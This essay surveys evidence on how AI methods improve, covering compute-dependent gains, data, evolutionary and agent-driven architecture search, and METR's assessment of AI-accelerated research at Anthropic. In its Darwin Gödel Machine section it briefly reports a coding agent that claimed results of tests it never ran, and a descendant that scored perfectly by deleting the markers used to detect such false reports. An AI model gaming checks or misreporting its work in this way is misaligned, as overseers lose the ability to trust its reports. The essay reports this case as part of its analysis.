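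If gains depend on scale, more compute also makes good ideas easier to notice. Forethought imagines a world that missed the Transformer. By 2026, even a badly built Transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one, so someone would almost certainly notice it. Forethought concludes that limiting the size of training runs would slow progress more than people had thought, and that trying to hold back new methods while compute keeps growing would slow it less.

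The paper's forecast is less certain if compute stops growing. Past progress at fixed compute now looks slower than it did before, which suggests that future progress would be slow too. But larger computers may have made possible new improvements that nobody has explored, in which case the past would be a poor guide.

### Data, reinforcement learning and reasoning

Better data has probably contributed more than better architectures in recent years, at least for small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with different combinations of recipe and text. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of improvements gave a 12-fold gain from text and a 3.7-fold gain from recipes.

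Patel and Han concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains again did not multiply. The newest recipe and text together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give about 44-fold.

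The improvement in data looks more like many small steps than a jump. People collected more of the web, removed duplicates, and trained programs to pick out useful pages. But Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less in large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they let people use more compute without training breaking down. An experiment at fixed compute can't measure that benefit.

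Reinforcement learning shows how small steps can lead to a jump. A model tries to solve problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, so a model that never succeeds learns nothing. A model with a 0.01 per cent chance of solving a problem will succeed at least once in 100 attempts only about 1 per cent of the time, while a model with a 5 per cent chance will do so more than 99 per cent of the time. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning began to work for language models partly because better data had made them good enough to solve some of the problems.

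The result was the reasoning models of late 2024, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Ho's article cites an estimate that the first of them gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as it would have from a tenfold increase in training compute, though they cost more to run. This looks like another large step, and it may also depend on scale, because small models gain less from this training. Nobody has yet measured how the gain changes with compute as carefully as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer.

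Ho's best guess is that software progress of all kinds, including improvements in data and post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Published estimates for pretraining range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

The price of using AI is easier to observe. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

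These prices also reflect cheaper chips, competition and distillation. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another study led by Gundlach, used only models with downloadable weights and adjusted for falling hardware prices. It estimated the algorithmic part at about 3-fold a year. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of that.

Here too, a steady average combines fast and slow declines. The price of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The average stays high partly because models keep reaching new scores, whose prices then start to fall quickly.

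### What the evidence does to the debate

The size of innovations in pretraining up to 2023 looks more like Yudkowsky's picture than Hanson's picture of many small contributions. One change of architecture accounts for nearly three quarters of the reconstructed gain on a log scale, while all the smaller refinements together account for about an eighth. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a similar spread from inside a laboratory, with frequent gains of about 1.2-fold, occasional gains of 2-fold and rare gains of 10-fold. If we include data, the many small contributions look more important.

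But the Transformer didn't put one project far ahead of the world, which Yudkowsky's prediction requires. Google published it, rivals adopted it within about a year, and most of its eventual advantage appeared only as many companies spent far more on compute. The benefits of one company's idea were spread widely, as Hanson expected.

Yudkowsky's prediction also depends on AI speeding up its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this feedback would sustain an acceleration by itself if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9 per cent per point, and the figure has been rising.

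Byrnes relates the findings to a different dispute, over whether researchers working on a given kind of AI quickly get close to the best possible efficiency. He considers the modest gains since 2018 some evidence, though not strong evidence, that they do. That would fit his expectation of a sudden advance if someone finds a completely different kind of AI.

### A large jump made from old parts

The Transformer, the invention behind the largest measured gain, was itself a recombination. Its designers took nearly all its parts from earlier work, and several working systems had already brought the attention mechanism closer to the form they used. A small step in design can therefore produce a large jump in performance, so progress through recombination doesn't have to be gradual.

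The Transformer's designers expected dropping recurrence to make it faster, and that speed later made it practical to train much larger models. But they could not have known from their tests that its lead over recurrent networks would grow to several hundredfold. Reasoning models have a similar history, since they combined reinforcement learning with written chains of thought, both of which already existed.

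Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that the field had been copying the wrong ratio of training data to model size. This correction, known as Chinchilla, fits neither picture neatly, because it introduced no new part and no theory predicted it.

Evolution has also produced inventions that became important only much later. Grasses existed for tens of millions of years before the climate became drier and grasslands spread across large parts of the continents. A method as important as the Transformer might already exist but look unimpressive in small tests. To find it, laboratories would have to train each candidate at many sizes and compare how steeply its loss falls as the models get larger.

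## When machines search for better AI methods

Computers can do much of this search themselves. Since the late 1980s, researchers have written programs that breed neural networks by copying the better ones with small changes. These programs literally use evolution, so researchers can measure what it contributes by running the same search without it.

### One search, step by step

In 2019 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published an evolutionary search for image classifiers, networks that name what a picture shows. Their program repeated a short cycle:

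1. It kept a population of 100 network designs, the first of which it had generated at random.
2. To select a parent, it drew 25 of the 100 at random and took the most accurate.
3. It copied the parent's design with one random mutation, such as replacing an operation with another from a fixed list or changing where an operation got its input.
4. It evaluated the child by training it briefly from random weights and measuring its accuracy on pictures held back from training.
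5. It added the child to the population, removed the oldest member, and kept an archive of every design it had tried.

The most accurate design has a 25 per cent chance of being included in each draw, and it wins every draw that includes it. If nothing better appears, it has about 25 children before it becomes the oldest. A moderately accurate design almost never has any. Removing the oldest design instead of the least accurate limits the effect of luck, because a design that scored well by chance soon disappears, and its line continues only if its children also score well.

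The program tried 20,000 designs on 450 graphics chips in about a week. The best one, AmoebaNet-A, did about as well on ImageNet as competing designs of the same size. An enlarged version set a record accuracy of 83.9 per cent. The search had used small pictures and small networks, so in this case the gain carried over to a larger scale.

### Inheriting what the parent learned

Real's networks inherited only a design, but in *Lamarckian Evolution of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Prellberg and Kramer (2018) also let children keep most of their parents' trained weights. Their program held one network at a time. It made a random change, such as adding a layer, trained the child for four passes through the data, and kept the child if it was more accurate than the parent. Occasionally it followed a less accurate child for a few steps in case further changes produced a better network.

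On a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the search with inherited weights reached 55 per cent accuracy after 128 passes in total, while the same search with fresh random weights for every child reached 46 per cent after 512. Four passes per child are too few to train a new network properly, so without inheritance the program favoured designs that learned quickly over designs that would have ended up better. Giving each child 16 passes raised the result without inheritance to 57 per cent, but the search with inheritance reached 61 per cent with the same total training. On two easier sets of pictures, inheritance made almost no difference.

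Prellberg and Kramer built every network from the same template, a stack of blocks that each contained a convolution, batch normalisation and ReLU. The program chose the number of blocks and, for each block, one of seven widths, three filter sizes and two step sizes. That makes 42 possible blocks and, ignoring a limit on step sizes, about 230 billion possible stacks of seven blocks. All of them use batch normalisation, ReLU and the Adam optimiser, which people had already invented and tested.

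### How much design was in the set-up

A random search shows how much such a template contributes. It draws designs from the same set, with no parents or mutations, and keeps the best. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tried random search on the designs available to DARTS, a leading search method of the time. It had an average error of 2.85 per cent on a standard set of small pictures, compared with 2.76 per cent for DARTS, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. People had built the set of designs from parts they knew to be good, so even a design picked almost at random was good.

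Real and other Google researchers removed much of this help in 2020 with a system called AutoML-Zero. Its programs started empty, and evolution filled them with basic mathematical operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying two tables of numbers. On some simple tasks, only about one program in a trillion worked, so random search was unlikely to find one. Evolution did much better.

AutoML-Zero searched for programs that could tell two kinds of picture apart. It first found linear models, then small neural networks trained by gradient descent. Later it found versions of other known techniques, including adding noise to the inputs and averaging the weights. Its best program was right 84.1 per cent of the time, compared with 82.2 per cent for a simple neural network designed by people. This was impressive for a search that started from nothing, but it mostly rediscovered known methods.

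Evolution, then, contributed more when people built less into the set-up, but the results were less advanced. Even in AutoML-Zero, people chose the tasks and divided every program into three parts, one to set the starting values, one to make predictions and one to learn from each example.

Some parts found by machines have nevertheless spread through the field. The Swish function, one of SwiGLU's parents, came from an automated search at Google in 2017, although other researchers had already proposed the same curve under another name. In 2021 David So and colleagues, also at Google, ran an evolutionary search that started from an ordinary Transformer. One change it found was squaring the output of ReLU, which Nvidia later used in Nemotron-4, a language model with 340 billion weights. But the Evolved Transformer, from an earlier search by So's group, did slightly worse than the plain Transformer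 in the re-test by Narang and colleagues. In each case people decided whether to copy what the machine had found, as they do with human inventions.

### Mutation with learned knowledge

Mutation in all these evolutionary searches was blind in the biologists' strict sense, because the program made changes with fixed odds, whether or not they were likely to help. Mutations proposed by a language model are guided variation, because a model trained on millions of programs and research papers is more likely to propose a sensible edit than a harmful one.

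Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, improves programs through a process that resembles evolution. People give it a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its archive and gives them to Gemini models with their scores, prompting the models to write an improved version. It runs and scores the new code, then stores promising results as possible parents. New programs therefore inherit code from earlier ones and are selected by their scores.

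AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity. For one operation used in training Gemini, it produced code that ran 23 per cent faster on average and cut total training time by 1 per cent, which implies the operation had taken about a twentieth of that time. This gain carried over directly to a large model because AlphaEvolve could measure the code's speed on the chips that would run it. A new architecture is much harder to evaluate because its effect on a large model appears only after an expensive training run.

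In DeepMind's own tests, AlphaEvolve did worse without the evolutionary part. But in 2026 Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal compared systems of this kind with simple alternatives, such as asking a language model for many separate programs and keeping the best. The simple methods did as well or better in mathematics, agent design and machine-learning competitions. In the mathematical problems, how experts had set up the search mattered more than the search method. Li and Talwalkar had reached much the same conclusion in 2019, when the mutations were far less capable.

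### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial, and so would progress entirely by design. Nobody has found a way to prove that a change to a practical AI system will be beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues published in 2025, tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

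The search starts with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. The agent edits its own software, while the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays the same. Each new version then attempts a set of programming tasks, and versions that still work go into an archive. When choosing which version to modify next, the program is more likely to pick one that solves many tasks but has produced few new versions, so less successful lines also get a chance.

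After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. In two comparison runs by Zhang and colleagues, the score reached 23 per cent when only the latest version could be a parent, and 39 per cent when the original agent made all the edits, so that improvements to the agents could not improve the editing. The archive therefore contributed more than self-improvement did, which fits Stanley and Lehman's argument about stepping stones.

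The evolved software also raised the score of a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19 to 59.5 per cent. But a run cost about $22,000, and the improvements were mostly practical, such as better editing tools and comparing several attempted solutions. They don't show whether the system could improve the training of a large model.

One run also showed how selection by a score can go wrong. An agent had been reporting results of tests it never ran, and the researchers asked it to fix this. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false reports.

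### An automated search for architectures

ASI-ARCH, published in July 2025 by a group based at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, came closer to the work of an architecture researcher. It started from DeltaNet, a linear attention design. One language-model agent proposed changes, another wrote and repaired the code, and a third analysed the results. The agents could draw on about 100 research papers and the archive of earlier experiments. The system chose which candidates to develop further using a combined score based on training loss, benchmarks and another language model's rating of the design.

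The system ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 hours of chip time, or roughly 11 hours each. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* reports that 106 of them, or 6 per cent, produced architectures better than existing ones. The title refers to the Go program that beat a world champion, but the gains were modest. The best design scored about one point more on average than Gated DeltaNet, a strong design by human researchers.

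Some of that point may be luck. The best of 106 equally good designs would typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above their average. If the standard deviation between repeated runs is 0.2 points, as in the re-test by Zhao and colleagues, chance alone would add half a point, and scores of smaller models can vary more. The final tests also used models with 340 million weights, about 8,000 times fewer than Kimi K3. It is unknown whether the designs would still be better at Kimi K3's size.

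The ideas behind the designs fit the theory of recombination well. By the group's own count, nearly half of the ideas in the 106 successful architectures came from the human papers, most of the rest came from analysing earlier experiments, and about 7 per cent were original. The successful designs also relied more on familiar parts, such as gates and small convolutions, than the unsuccessful ones did.

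### Evolving a model and its software together

By 2026, search systems were passing on written lessons and trained weights as well as code. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia, 2026) describes a system from the company Impulse AI that writes complete machine-learning programs for data competitions. Before changing a program, the system diagnoses its errors. For example, if a program does much better on its training data than on other data, the system may suggest a change that discourages memorising. The changed program keeps the rest of its parent's code but has to run and get its own score.

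The choice of parents balances quality against variety. One version weights each program by its quality, scored from 0 to 1 with 0.5 as average, divided by one plus the number of children it already has. A program with a quality of 0.8 and four children has a weight of 0.16. An average program with no children has a weight of 0.5, so it is about three times as likely to be the next parent. The system also records which types of edit have led to improvements and uses those more often. It applies lessons from one competition to later ones.

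Impulse AI's system reached the medal standard in 19 of 22 competitions, including 11 at gold level. These results came from a development campaign in which the team received grades between runs and could adjust its approach, so they don't show how often the system would succeed unaided. The company also didn't test how much each part of the search contributed. The competitions involve building fairly small predictors, so success in them is weak evidence about methods for large language models.

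*When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoEvo-RSI, which evolves both a language model and its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. The researchers built it to deal with mismatches between the two. For example, an otherwise correct request for a tool fails if the model writes it in a different format from the one a new harness requires. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar problem inside networks, where a mixture of old and new parts could do worse than a set of old parts that fitted together.

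In each round, an agent examines the current system's failures and searches an archive of earlier harnesses and models. Several editors then each choose a harness from any generation and revise it. The agent pairs each revised harness with an earlier version of the model, or with a merger of several versions. The most successful pair attempts a set of training tasks, and the model trains further on its correct solutions. The new pair replaces the current one only if it does better by a set margin on separate validation tasks.

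So a child can inherit its harness from one generation and its weights from another. Su and colleagues' 9-billion-weight model ended up 14 points ahead of the far larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro at identifying which agent in a team had caused a failure, and 5 points ahead of GLM-5.3 at carrying out instructions for several household devices at once. But it was trained specifically for these kinds of task, and Su and colleagues demonstrate the method only on this one small model. The agent that plans the changes also stays the same throughout, so the system does not get better at improving itself.

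Of the systems from 2025 and 2026 described here, only AlphaEvolve clearly improved the training of a leading model, and it did so by making existing calculations faster. The leading laboratories also use AI less formally in their research. People choose the problems, and agents write code, run experiments and analyse results. The best public evidence about how much this speeds up progress comes from Anthropic.

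### What METR found at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

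METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this information could speed up other developers. The main public statements about the acceleration therefore rest on quite different grounds.

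| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before | Measured with benchmarks |
| AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration | METR's judgement, with the reasons redacted |
| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration in the next year | METR's judgement, with the analysis redacted |
| Anthropic has met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration | Anthropic's expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress |

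The measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The result applies to well-specified tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

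Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's unreleased models show that faster progress continued after Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The released models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise the old rate of progress.

It is less certain what caused the acceleration than that it happened. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but thinks that factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's jump in ability, quotes Anthropic as attributing the gains it could identify to human research. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, who had made the advances without significant help from AI. People can evidently still produce an important jump, even in a laboratory that uses AI heavily.

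METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. The acceleration so far has therefore come from people and AI working together, not from AI systems developing their successors on their own.

### What Anthropic expects

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI dramatically speeds up its own progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that one way to meet this threshold is for one year to bring as much progress as two years did before, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The policy applies if the company observes or expects such a doubling.

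On 10 November, in a filing for its public share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size and timing of the expected acceleration, and Anthropic's redactions kept its forecasts for future models out of METR's published assessment.

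It had already been hard to separate observation from expectation. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version of Anthropic's report, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

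Outside forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) go further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Their forecast extrapolates a recent trend whose causes are mostly hidden from the public, and it assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

### More trials or better predictions?

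A doubled rate of progress implies that AI has sped up researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose that better methods used to supply 60 per cent of progress and growth in training compute supplied the other 40. If compute keeps growing as before, methods must supply 160 instead of 60 to double the total from 100 to 200, so they have to improve about 2.7 times as fast.

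Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter equally, so the rate of improvement depends on the square root of their product. With the same compute, making methods improve 2.7 times as fast takes about seven times as much labour. Her range is four to nine times, and she raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her figure depends heavily on the assumed formula, though Anthropic's staff have informally estimated a speed-up of about 12 times.

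If this is roughly right, and experimental compute kept growing at its old pace, Anthropic now gets more progress from each unit of compute. That suggests AI is doing more than running far more of the same experiments. It might be choosing better experiments, which would be a move towards design. It might be finding ways to test ideas in smaller models, which would allow more trials. Or it might be preventing coding mistakes that used to waste whole runs.

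Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of experimental compute would hold back progress, but that a shortage could still do so later. If it does, better predictions will become more valuable, because they are the main way to reduce the number of trials needed.

It is easier to see evidence that AI has made trials quicker to run than evidence that it has improved foresight. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to the company's programs as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. A comment on Kwa's post says that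 in software products, agents let people test more ideas more easily but good ideas turn up about as often as before, which would mean faster trial and error without better foresight.

There is also some evidence of better prediction. In the study by Lin, Wang and colleagues, an AI system that had seen 300 earlier results made far fewer harmful suggestions than another system. Knowledge of earlier trials can evidently make later proposals much less blind. But those suggestions all concerned the same set of training recipes, and skill at adjusting familiar recipes may not help a system predict the effect of a new kind of layer.

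Both kinds of improvement can be large at once, and their effects multiply. Suppose a laboratory used to test 100 ideas a month, of which 10 helped, and with AI it tests 1,000, of which 200 help. It now gets 20 times as many useful results, with a factor of 10 from testing more ideas and a factor of 2 from testing better ones. The public figures support a large first factor but provide little evidence about the second.

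Automated research should make the second factor easier to measure. An AI agent can record a prediction before every run with almost no extra effort, which human researchers rarely do, and systems such as Impulse AI's already log their failed attempts. A laboratory could use these records to apply the prediction test for design and see whether its agents' predictions improve with each new generation of models.
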